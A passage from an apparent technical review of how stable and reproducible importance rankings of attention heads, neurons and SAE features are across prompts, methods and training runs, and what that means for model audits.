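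Two rankings of heads could agree perfectly even if the heads respond to different information. The method selects signals by their effect on attention, which may differ from their effect on the answer, although removing subsets of the signals often did affect IOI performance.

Rewording does not always matter this much. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that rate text. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions had a Jaccard index of 0.749 over their top 200 edges. The index was 0.65–0.70 for circuits from two halves of the original data and below 0.05 for random edges, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than resampling did. But rewording an instruction is a milder change than rebuilding the sentence the model has to complete.

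### Many circuits for one computation

Low overlap can also occur when the computation stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in which only the frequency of the words varied. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model must produce the target.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they drew three sets of prompts and found a circuit for each set, which gave 75 circuits. Their search algorithm, ACDC, applies resample ablation to each edge and deletes the edge if the output barely changes.

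Pairs of circuits from the same band had a slightly higher Jaccard index than pairs from different bands, by 0.013–0.032. To test whether this difference reflected specialisation, the researchers added the edges that appeared in only one condition to the core of edges common to all five. In Pythia-410M, this raised accuracy by 45.0 percentage points on the edges' own condition and by 43.4 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 2.4 points. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own condition, so these edges mostly helped with copying in general.

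Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the prompts used to find the others. Redundant edges would produce this pattern, because a small difference in the prompts can change which of them the search keeps.

For the same reason, the edges common to all circuits can be a poor summary. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of that accuracy in every model except the smallest.

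These results and those of the template experiment could both be right for their own tasks. The copying circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.37–0.79, far above the near-zero overlap between the two groups of agreement templates. Changing word frequency leaves the prompt's structure unchanged, whereas a new template may require the model to find the subject or the names in another way.

### Swapping circuits between input sets

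A transfer test measures whether a circuit found on one set of inputs works on another. Let $f_{ij}$ be the faithfulness of the circuit from set $i$ when tested on set $j$. The loss from using the wrong circuit is

$$\Delta_{ij} = f_{jj} - f_{ij}$$

If the loss is close to zero in both directions, the circuits probably describe the same mechanism. A large loss in both directions suggests different mechanisms. These losses need to be compared against a noise level, such as the loss between two circuits from the same set.

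*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost faithfulness when swapped between variants of a task that requires tracking which items in a text belong together. On one variant, faithfulness fell from 93% with the variant's own circuit to 39% with a circuit from another variant. In the opposite direction, it fell from 108% to 96%. Both losses exceeded the noise, but the first was more than four times as large as the second.

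The Jaccard index for this pair of circuits was 0.46, but the index is the same in both directions, so it cannot show this asymmetry. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different word-frequency conditions had a lower average index, 0.37, but using a circuit from one condition on another lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points on average. Overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing.

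A loss in only one direction is harder to interpret. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rare words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits found on common words scored 71.7% on rare ones. The rare-word circuits were also larger, so the common-word circuits may have lacked some edges that rare words need, even if both kinds of word use the same mechanism. Comparing circuits of equal size would help distinguish an effect of size from a difference in mechanism.

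The result also depends on how finely the test separates edges. A fine test preserves only the circuit's edges, while a coarse test preserves every outgoing edge of any unit with at least one edge in the circuit, so information can flow through edges that the search excluded. For the core common to all five conditions, the coarse test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and by 85 points in the largest. Two circuits with different edges can easily both pass a coarse test because it preserves the same extra edges for both.

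Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend the fine test for this reason. A coarse test is still appropriate for claiming that a set of heads is sufficient, as long as the result isn't used as evidence for particular edges. Signals like those Franco and colleagues traced are even finer than edges, and two circuits might share every edge but carry different signals along them.

As another check, the researchers swapped activations, copying the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one word-frequency band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was near the end of each network. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so the result is weaker evidence about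 how the model found it.

The study also lacks a positive control, a case where the mechanism is known to differ and the tests detect it. The researchers call this their most important limitation. They tried using a task that required copying in the reverse direction as a control, but the model got 0% right. The failed swaps in Qwen do at least show that a transfer test can detect a difference.

### Stable rankings that are not specific

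The opposite problem is a ranking that hardly changes because the same units rank highest for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science exam questions.

The researchers scored units on 1,000 prompts per task and selected the top 10% for each prompt. They defined a task's circuit as the units selected on at least half of its prompts. Reuse is the share of the units selected for a single prompt that belongs to the task's circuit.

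To measure specificity, they removed each circuit and tested the model on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. The table gives the results with EAP-IG scores.

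| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse within a task | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 36.1 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were very consistent but not specific to their tasks. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random units of the same number and type, but the circuit was about equally important for other tasks. The neuron circuits were specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Still, 3.9% is well above chance, because if 10% of neurons were picked at random on each of 1,000 prompts, practically none would appear on half of them.

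Zeroing a large set of units might damage any task, so the researchers also tried mean ablation, replacing the units' activations with their averages over the target task's corrupted prompts. They got the same pattern. The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs and at 0.86 for neurons.

Part of the overlap between tasks comes from ranking MLPs and heads together. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLPs and 208 heads, so the top 10% contains 24 units. On addition, an average of 23.7 of these were MLPs. Any two lists of 24 drawn from the same 26 MLPs share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least $22/26$, or 0.85, whatever the tasks are. Ranking heads separately from MLPs would remove this constraint.

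Across all five models, EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23 when one came from EAP-IG and the other from relevance patching, a method that changes how gradients pass through the network. Changing the scoring method therefore affected these circuits more than changing the task did. The specificity gap for heads and MLPs was larger with relevance patching, at 5.4 points, but still far below the gap for neurons.

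In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. On IOI, removing the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. The researchers conclude that the recurring features encode the template and the features that select the name vary between prompts. The comparison is uneven, however, because each prompt's own list probably contained several times as many features.

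*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more encouraging but mixed results for removing groups of features that are active together. Removing the groups for facts about countries left accuracy on other tasks at or near 100% in most cases, but removing the groups for changing verb forms lowered accuracy across all the tasks, to as low as 62–73%.

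### Units shared between kinds of agreement

Overlap between tasks is more informative when it increases with the similarity of the tasks. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found this pattern in the units that respond to ungrammatical sentences. They selected the top 1% of units by differences in activation, so the ranking itself does not measure the effect of ablation.

For each of the 67 grammatical patterns, the researchers selected units separately on two halves of the sentence pairs. The two selections overlapped by 63% to 95%, compared with 1% for randomly chosen units. As a control, they also split grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups and treated one as ungrammatical. The overlap was again about 1%, so units with generally large or variable activations do not explain the result.

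No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 patterns in any model, and the most widely shared unit was in the top 1% for 52. Overlap was highest among patterns that involve agreement. Patterns of agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this book", "these books") shared 69% of their units on average, and patterns of subject–verb agreement shared 40%. Different categories of agreement shared 15–23% with each other, but only 6–8% with patterns that do not involve agreement. Patterns involving quantifiers overlapped little with each other, although each had its own consistent set of units.

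The agreement result is good evidence that the models reuse units for related grammatical jobs, but some of the sharing may be less specific. When the researchers replaced nouns or verbs to make sentences odd in meaning but still grammatical, the units that responded overlapped by 13% with the agreement units, only slightly below the lowest overlap between agreement categories. Consistency also did not predict importance, since ablating the units did not cause significantly larger losses for patterns whose units were more repeatable.

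The overlap in Gemma varied similarly across languages. Agreement patterns in English and Russian shared 10% of their units on average, and those in English and Chinese shared 2%. In a comparison of 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement.

### Stability across subtasks and generalisation

If a model uses one general method for a task, its rankings should be similar across different parts of that task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed using this similarity to predict where a model will generalise well. Sun divides a task into subtasks, scores every edge on each, and defines stability as the average Spearman correlation between the scores of two randomly chosen subtasks:

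$$\text{stability} = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big]$$

Here $c_s$ is the list of edge scores on subtask $s$. If the task can sensibly be divided in several ways, the lowest average is used. Using edge scores avoids having to choose a cut-off for which edges belong to the circuit.

Sun studied addition in Gemma-2-2B, dividing it into 64 subtasks by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. Sun then linked subtasks whose scores correlated at 0.6 or more, which produced about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were mostly in a different group from problems with the longer number second, although the order doesn't change the sum. When adding a six-digit and a two-digit number, the model got 70% right with the six-digit number first and 47% with the two-digit number first.

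High stability is not always desirable. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Boolean expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value doesn't change the answer, but the model's edge scores changed and its performance fell by 40%. In expressions that contain both "not" and "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should process the two versions differently. The edge scores changed here too, but performance was much more stable.

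These results suggest that instability causes errors, but they do not prove it. Poor performance could instead cause low stability. When a model often fails on a subtask, the gap between its right and wrong answers may be small, which would make the edge scores noisier and lower the correlation. Comparing each correlation with the reliability of the scores within a subtask would help rule out this explanation.

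In a third experiment, Sun found that asking two larger models to reason step by step raised accuracy and stability on questions about sports. But the five subtasks were random splits of one dataset, and Sun acknowledges that these measure variation in the scores rather than differences between kinds of question. The higher stability could also come from units that matter for any step-by-step answer. A comparison with an unrelated task would show whether it does.

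## Rankings across separate training runs

Within one trained network, head 9.9 is the same head no matter which prompts researchers use to rank it. After retraining, the head in that position may do a different job, so anyone comparing rankings across runs must first decide which heads in the two networks correspond.

### Why head numbers mean nothing across runs

The heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and their outputs add up. If someone exchanges two heads along with all their weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. This property is known as permutation symmetry, and neurons have it too. Let $W_1$ be the matrix that feeds a layer of neurons, $W_2$ the matrix that carries their outputs away, $\sigma$ the nonlinear function applied to each neuron separately, and $P$ a matrix that puts the neurons in another order. Then

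$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{\top})\,\sigma(P W_1 x)$$

because it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after $\sigma$, and $P^{\top}$ undoes it. A layer of 12 heads has $12!$ orderings, about 479 million, and they all give the same network.

Training does not favour any ordering of the heads within a layer, because their starting weights come from the same random distribution and the same learning rule updates them all. If one head in a 12-head layer learns to copy names, it is equally likely to be in any of the 12 positions. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, likewise calls a head's position within its layer arbitrary. Comparing two runs by head number would therefore give an average rank correlation of zero within each layer, even if both runs had learned the same set of heads. The correlation over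 the whole network could still be positive, because some layers matter more than others and layers, unlike heads within a layer, are not interchangeable.

All of this assumes that the starting weights differ. If the seed changes only the order of the training data, head 9.9 starts with the same weights in both networks and may well develop the same function.

### Four ways to be the same

Trott lists five respects in which parts of two networks can correspond: their function, their position, when they develop during training, how they relate to other parts, and where they lie in the space of weights. For importance rankings, it helps to separate four claims:

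- Two heads have the same index if they have the same layer and head number.
- They have the same role if they do the same thing, such as attending to the previous token.
- They have the same depth if they sit in the same layer, or equally far through the network.
- They have the same importance if ablating them does the same damage, or if they hold the same rank.

None of these guarantees the others, except that units with the same index are at the same depth when the architecture is the same. Head 5.2 in one run and head 6.7 in another might both attend to the previous token but differ greatly in importance because the second network has another head that does the same thing.

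Role is the natural basis for matching units across runs, but a unit's role depends on the prompts used to define it. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads in Pythia models that help work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, head 3.2 directed 76% of its attention from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, 3.7 standard deviations above the average head.

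But that word always came immediately before the noun, so a head that only looks back one token would score just as well. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted a phrase between the two words ("tense kind of atmosphere") and, in another test, used a verb to settle the meaning. The candidate heads in the smallest model handled these changes poorly, while several in the 410-million-parameter model were robust to them. Ablating the candidates impaired performance, particularly in the smallest model, so they did contribute to the task. But a researcher who matched heads between runs using only the original sentences could pair a head that responds to meaning with one that responds only to position.

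### Best matches and one-to-one matches

Once there is a similarity score for every pair of heads, there are two common ways to match them. Suppose run A and run B each have two heads in a layer, with these (invented) similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

A best-match score pairs each head in run A with the most similar head in run B. Here it pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, for an average similarity of 0.94. A one-to-one matching, usually computed with the Hungarian algorithm, uses each head only once. It pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for an average of 0.68.

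The first figure doesn't show that run A has two copies of a head that appears only once in run B. It also depends on the direction of the comparison, since starting from run B gives an average of 0.68. Both methods correctly ignore head numbers, but only the one-to-one matching produces pairs whose ranks a researcher can correlate.

### A comparison of 1,210 small transformers

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* uses best-match scores to compare 26 kinds of small transformer. Twenty-four of these vary in number of layers (2, 4 or 8), heads per layer (8 or 16), whether they have MLPs, and training algorithm (Adam or AdamW). The other two are the size of GPT-2 small, one trained with each algorithm. The researchers trained 50 networks of each smaller kind and 5 of each larger kind, each from different random starting weights.

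They ran 100 prompts through every network and recorded each head's attention pattern, the table of weights that shows how much each token attends to every token before it. The stability of head $i$ in run $m$ is

$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\big(A_i^{m}(p),\, A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts, $A_i^m(p)$ is the head's attention pattern on prompt $p$, and $j$ ranges over the heads in the same layer of run $n$. The cosine similarity treats each table as one long list of numbers. A head with a stability of 1 has a perfect counterpart in every other run.

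In an 8-layer network with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Other deep networks showed the same dip. In those with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually 40–80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper networks. When the researchers allowed a head to match heads in any layer of the other network, most still matched one at the same depth, but middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often. A head's depth is therefore much more consistent across training runs than its index.

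Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between weight size and stability was negative in all 18 kinds of network with at least four layers, with a median of about −0.69. The correlations reported for two-layer networks are all 1 or −1 because any two points lie on a straight line, so they are uninformative.

This suggested that limiting the growth of weights might help. AdamW does this by shrinking all weights slightly at each step, separately from the learning signal. With AdamW, heads were clearly more stable in networks that had 8 or 12 layers or lacked MLPs, but only slightly more stable in shallow networks with MLPs. The networks' ability to predict text barely changed. If the gain is real, AdamW is an easy way to get more reproducible heads, because it requires only a different training setting.

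The residual stream was more consistent across training runs than the heads that write to it. The researchers compared the stream between runs using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same prompts relative to one another, so the networks' coordinates don't need to match. The result is consistent with the networks predicting text about equally well despite their different heads. But CKA and the cosine between attention patterns are different scales, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much more consistent the stream is. The paper also warns that CKA can be misleading.

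### What a similarity of 0.70 means

The cosine between attention patterns has no natural zero. Attention weights are never negative, so no two heads can score below zero, and heads with quite different jobs can score well above it. Take a head that always attends to the previous token and one that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their similarity is

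$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}}{n}}$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. This affects how to read one of the study's other results. The researchers cut the same 20 texts to between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as prompts got longer, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall is probably arithmetic, since mismatched heads look more alike on short prompts. A perfectly matched pair would stay at 1 at any length, though, so the fall does confirm that many matches are imperfect.

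Heads in the first and last layers tended to resemble the other heads in their own layer, while middle-layer heads were the most distinctive. A head that resembles its neighbours is easy to match, because almost any head in the same layer of another run will do. The dip in the middle layers may therefore reflect more specialised heads rather than less consistent training. Subtracting each head's average similarity to all the heads in the other run from its best-match score could distinguish these explanations. The number of candidates also affects match scores, since the best of 16 tends to be better than the best of 8. This may be why the gap between layers was slightly smaller in networks with 16 heads per layer.

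The benefit of AdamW has a similar alternative explanation. Smaller query weights make attention more even, and two heads with nearly even attention look alike even if they do different things. If AdamW also made heads within a single network more alike, the higher stability would be weak evidence that heads learned the same roles in each run.

### Similar attention is not equal importance

An attention pattern shows which positions a head attends to, but not what information it copies or how later layers use it. Two heads with identical patterns can write different information to the residual stream, and ablating them can have very different effects.

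The study measured importance only within one network of each kind. The researchers set each head's output to zero, recorded the rise in perplexity on the 100 prompts, and correlated that rise with stability across the heads of each layer. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, but overall the correlations became more negative in later layers. The researchers conclude from this trend that unstable heads matter more in deeper layers.

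This is weak support for a striking claim. With 8 heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and with 16 heads, about 0.50. A correlation within a layer also compares heads only with others in that layer, so it can't show that unstable heads in late layers matter more than unstable heads in early ones. The lay summary of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, published for ICML 2026, claims only that unstable heads are relatively more important in *some* deeper layers.

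The study also does not test whether an importance ranking persists after retraining. That would require ablating every head in at least two runs, pairing the heads one to one by behaviour, and correlating the importance scores of the pairs. The total importance of each layer and the share of importance held by the top few heads can be compared across runs without pairing, because neither depends on how the heads are numbered.

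### The same role in nine Pythia runs

The Pythia models are useful for this question because their developers released several training runs of the smaller sizes, with many checkpoints from each. Trott used nine runs at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, to study heads that attend to the previous token. He scored each head by the share of attention each token gives to the one before it, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first. He computed this score on ten English stories at 16 points in training and followed the highest-scoring head in each run.

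In all four model sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The curves for two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for runs of different sizes. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier and more strongly. The position of the strongest heads varied more than the timing. In the smallest model, they were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

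The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that stay near zero, rise once at about the same step and then level off will correlate strongly. Each point is also the maximum over all heads, so the curve would look the same if one head replaced another as the highest-scoring. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and notes that their effect on the model's predictions remains untested.

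In 2024, Tigges and colleagues found a similar mix of regularity and change when they traced circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm stayed stable, but the components that carried it out, and their number, could change. Trott adds that the circuits developed at similar times in models of different sizes. Comparisons between sizes can cover only roles and relative depth, because models with different numbers of heads can't be matched head for head.

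### Ten runs, ten leading heads

Yao and colleagues (October 2026) tested causal effects on subject–verb agreement across ten training runs of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. They used phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet".

They scored each head by the smaller of two measures, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears under mean ablation. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards the opposite verb when the head receives its value from a partner sentence with "key" instead of "keys". The table shows the top head in each run shortly after the model had learned agreement and at the end of training. The last column gives the number of top-ranked neurons at the subject's position that together reach 50% on both measures.

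| Run | Top head, step 2,000 | Top head, step 143,000 | Neurons, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.11 (70%) | 22.11 (65%) | 12 |
| 1 | 19.15 (90%) | 19.15 (81%) | 6 |
| 2 | 23.10 (49%) | 21.9 (34%) | 48 |
| 3 | 23.11 (56%) | 23.0 (53%) | 30 |
| 4 | 17.8 (94%) | 22.6 (71%) | 255 |
| 5 | 20.15 (80%) | 20.15 (88%) | 29 |
| 6 | 21.6 (42%) | 22.4 (56%) | 8 |
| 7 | 17.3 (69%) | 17.3 (51%) | 14 |
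| 8 | 22.7 (85%) | 16.13 (49%) | 14 |
| 9 | 23.1 (59%) | 16.14 (32%) | 58 |

Each of the ten runs ended with a different top head. Permutation symmetry makes this likely even if all ten learned the same mechanism. The top heads all lie in layers 16 to 23, which contain 128 heads, and ten random picks from 128 would all be different about 70% of the time.

The other differences are more informative because they do not depend on numbering. The best head scored 88% in run 5 and 32% in run 9, so an auditor who studied only the top head would see most of the mechanism in run 5 and perhaps a third of it in run 9. The neuron counts vary even more, but they are approximate because Yao and colleagues tested sets whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them. A list of the top ten neurons would cover the whole set in run 1 and a small fraction of it in run 9.

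The top head also changed during training in six of the ten runs, and the top three changed membership in all ten. Median accuracy on agreement was high throughout, at 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end. A head number refers to the same head throughout a run, so these are real changes in which heads matter most. Some of the difference between finished runs may therefore come from similar changes during training. Two networks that reorganise at different speeds would have different rankings at step 143,000 even if they were heading for similar arrangements.

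The set of needed neurons changed abruptly in runs 3 and 4, which both had sudden spikes in training loss. None of the 12 neurons that run 3 needed at step 50,000 was among the 30 it needed at the end, although the spike did not damage its agreement behaviour. In run 4, one of 35 neurons remained in the set, and the model lost much of its ability and had to relearn agreement. In the other eight runs, more than half of the neurons in the smaller of two successive sets also appeared in the larger one, except once early in run 5, when 43% did. A ranking from one saved copy can thus be nearly useless for a later copy of the same network, even when a behavioural test shows no difference.

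### A classifier whose head numbers agree

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* reports the opposite result. The researchers trained their 16-head particle classifier with five seeds and averaged the zero-ablation scores for each head number across seeds. Head 0.1 (layer 0, head 1) scored 1.49 and head 1.3 scored 1.47, with standard deviations of about 0.05. The same six heads ranked highest with every seed, and only their order varied. The paper treats this as evidence that the circuit reflects the task and the data rather than the random starting weights.

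This much agreement is suspicious, given permutation symmetry. Even if all five networks had learned the same mechanism from independent starting weights, its heads would have landed in different positions, and averaging by head number would have mixed unrelated heads. The averages within a layer would then have been similar, and the standard deviations large.

The classifier computes four numbers for every pair of particles and adds one of them to each head's attention. Heads with the same index receive the same one in every layer, so a reordering that preserves the network must reorder the heads in all four layers in the same way. That leaves $4! = 24$ possible orderings instead of $24^4 = 331{,}776$. The six top heads are 1 and 2 in layer 0, then 0, 1 and 3 in layer 1, and head 3 in layer 3. Only one of the 24 orderings leaves this set unchanged, so the chance that four further runs would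 all happen to agree with the first is still only $(1/24)^4$, or 1 in 331,776.

The most likely explanation is that the five networks started from the same weights and the seeds changed only something else, such as the order of the training data. The paper does not report what the seeds controlled. The networks were not identical, since their test scores differ slightly, but other figures also suggest that they were very similar. The paper's analysis of pairs of heads, which by default uses only the first seed, implies scores of 1.51 for head 0.1 and 1.50 for head 1.3, within about half a standard deviation of the five-seed averages. The standard deviation is also between 0.050 and 0.056 whether a head scores 1.49 or −0.11. Such a uniform spread suggests variation in something common to all heads, such as the intact network's mean logit difference.

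The results for pairs of heads are another reason to check the code. For each of the four pairs of top heads in the same layer, the reported damage from removing both is within 0.001 of the damage from removing only the less important one. For example, removing heads 0.1 and 0.2 together does 0.73 of damage, less than half as much as removing 0.1 alone. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but a script that restored the first head before removing the second would produce the same numbers.

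A simple experiment would settle whether the top head's position comes from the starting weights. It would swap heads 1 and 2 in every layer before training, along with the pairwise numbers they receive, and then train with the same data order. If the top head moves from 0.1 to 0.2, its position came from the starting weights. If the seeds did share those weights, the study still shows that the ranking is stable when the rest of the training process changes, but this is a much weaker finding than stability across independent runs.

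### When the units themselves are learned

An SAE is trained in a second run, separate from the model's own, and that run can change which units there are to rank. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights.

SAE features have no natural order either, so Paulo and Belrose matched them one to one. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. They matched the features once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

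Two SAEs trained on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Matching each feature to the most similar one, without requiring one-to-one matches, left the share essentially unchanged, so the matching method matters less here than it could for attention heads.

Even with nine SAEs trained on the same Pythia MLP from different seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero as more SAEs were added. Many of these unmatched features were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test rated that description highly. Its counterpart in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to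 short fragments inside longer words. Features found by more SAEs tended to have better descriptions, however.

The overlap depends a lot on how the SAE is designed and trained. It fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the SAE more features or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs that penalise the total amount of activity were more consistent than those that keep only a fixed number of the most active features (TopK). Earlier studies of smaller SAEs, trained on GPT-2 with the activity penalty, found that over 90% of features were shared. The 30% figure therefore applies to one large TopK SAE, not to SAEs in general.

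Shared starting weights can create false agreement here too. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs. The DeepMind team that built the collection told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably depends on that.

### Different features, same space

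A low share of matching features does not always mean that two SAEs found different information. Suppose the first SAE has three features along perpendicular directions $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and the second has

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2e_1 + 2e_2 - e_3),\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-e_1 + 2e_2 + 2e_3),\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2e_1 - e_2 + 2e_3)$$

These directions are also perpendicular, and they span the same three-dimensional space, so ablating all three features removes the same information in either SAE. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so under the 0.7 rule the SAEs share no features. Comparing the spaces that groups of features span would reveal the agreement.

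A ranking of individual features can change even when the space does not. Suppose one SAE has a feature for adverbs of frequency, with an ablation effect of 1.0. Another SAE trained on the same model has separate features for "often" and "sometimes", each with an effect of 0.5. Both SAEs also have an unrelated feature with an effect of 0.7, which ranks second in the first SAE and first in the second. Ablating the two adverb features together would give a fairer comparison.

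Paulo and Belrose cite work by Marks and colleagues (2024), who improved TopK SAEs by training two from different seeds and pushing their features to align. This may well produce better features, but because the training pushes the two SAEs to agree, their agreement is not independent evidence that the features are real. A fair test would compare these features with those from a separately trained pair.

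### Going back to neurons

Neurons are already part of the model, so identifying them does not require a second training run, as it does for the directions found by an SAE. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing neurons together would generally change what the network computes, while reordering them would not. Individual neurons are therefore built into the network's structure in a way that SAE directions are not.

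In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Yao and colleagues at Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They used this to argue against the usual objection to interpreting single neurons, which is that they respond to many unrelated things. They also cite Arora and colleagues (2026), who found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features.

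In their own study, for example, they built a circuit for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B from 18 neurons and one attention head. Mean-ablating this circuit removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Mean-ablating the same head and all the neurons in the layers and positions they considered, about 6,000 times as many neurons, removed 83%. They chose the circuit partly by hand and present it as one main route for the information, not as the whole mechanism.

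Ranking neurons instead of SAE features removes one source of instability, because researchers who study the same model all have the same list of units. The order can still depend on how they compute the ranking. When Yao and colleagues changed how the gradient passes through later MLPs, the two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

Neuron rankings cannot be compared directly across separately trained models, because permutation symmetry makes neuron indices arbitrary. The number of neurons needed to account for the same share of the effect also varied from 6 to 255 across the ten Pythia-410M runs. Yao and colleagues compared neuron sets only within a run, where an index always refers to the same neuron. Comparing runs would require matching neurons by when they are active on the same text, ablating the matched neurons in each network, and checking whether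 the pairs have similar ranks.

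## What unstable rankings mean for audits

An audit here means a check that has to support a claim about a particular model. The developer may run it before release, or an outside body may run it later. People who did not do the experiments will rely on the result, for example to decide whether a hospital can use the model. A ranking that might change when the experiments are repeated seems a poor basis for such a decision.

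### The argument from instability

The sceptical argument is short:

1. Audit evidence must be reproducible.
2. Importance rankings often are not reproducible.
3. Importance rankings therefore cannot serve as audit evidence.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) think many interpretability findings go unused in medicine and autonomous systems because nobody can certify them. They want better auditing rather than less interpretability. Méloux and colleagues warn that unstable results can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

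It is reasonable to expect an audit's finding to be reproducible, but not every step that led to it. Two teams trying to provoke a harmful answer will usually find different prompts, but anyone can rerun each prompt and see the answer. A ranking can likewise be a way of searching for a finding. Lazaridis and colleagues got very different neuron rankings from different looping generations, but they still used the rankings to find three neurons whose removal nearly stopped the looping on new prompts. Another researcher could repeat that removal without reproducing the rankings.

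Unit importance rankings can fail to reproduce for several reasons, some of which don't matter to an audit. Ten training runs of Pythia-410M produced ten different top heads, but an auditor of one finished model has only one set of weights to explain. Differences between runs matter when someone wants to apply a finding to a retrained or updated model.

Disagreement between ablation methods can also be harmless, because the methods may measure different things, as zero and mean ablation do. But an auditor can only rely on this explanation if they chose the method for a reason and name that method in the claim, not if they tried four methods and reported the most convenient result.

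Disagreement between rankings from two samples of the same prompts is a real failure, because both rankings are meant to answer the same question. Using more prompts usually helps. If the order of two units is still unclear, auditors should report that the units are about equally important.

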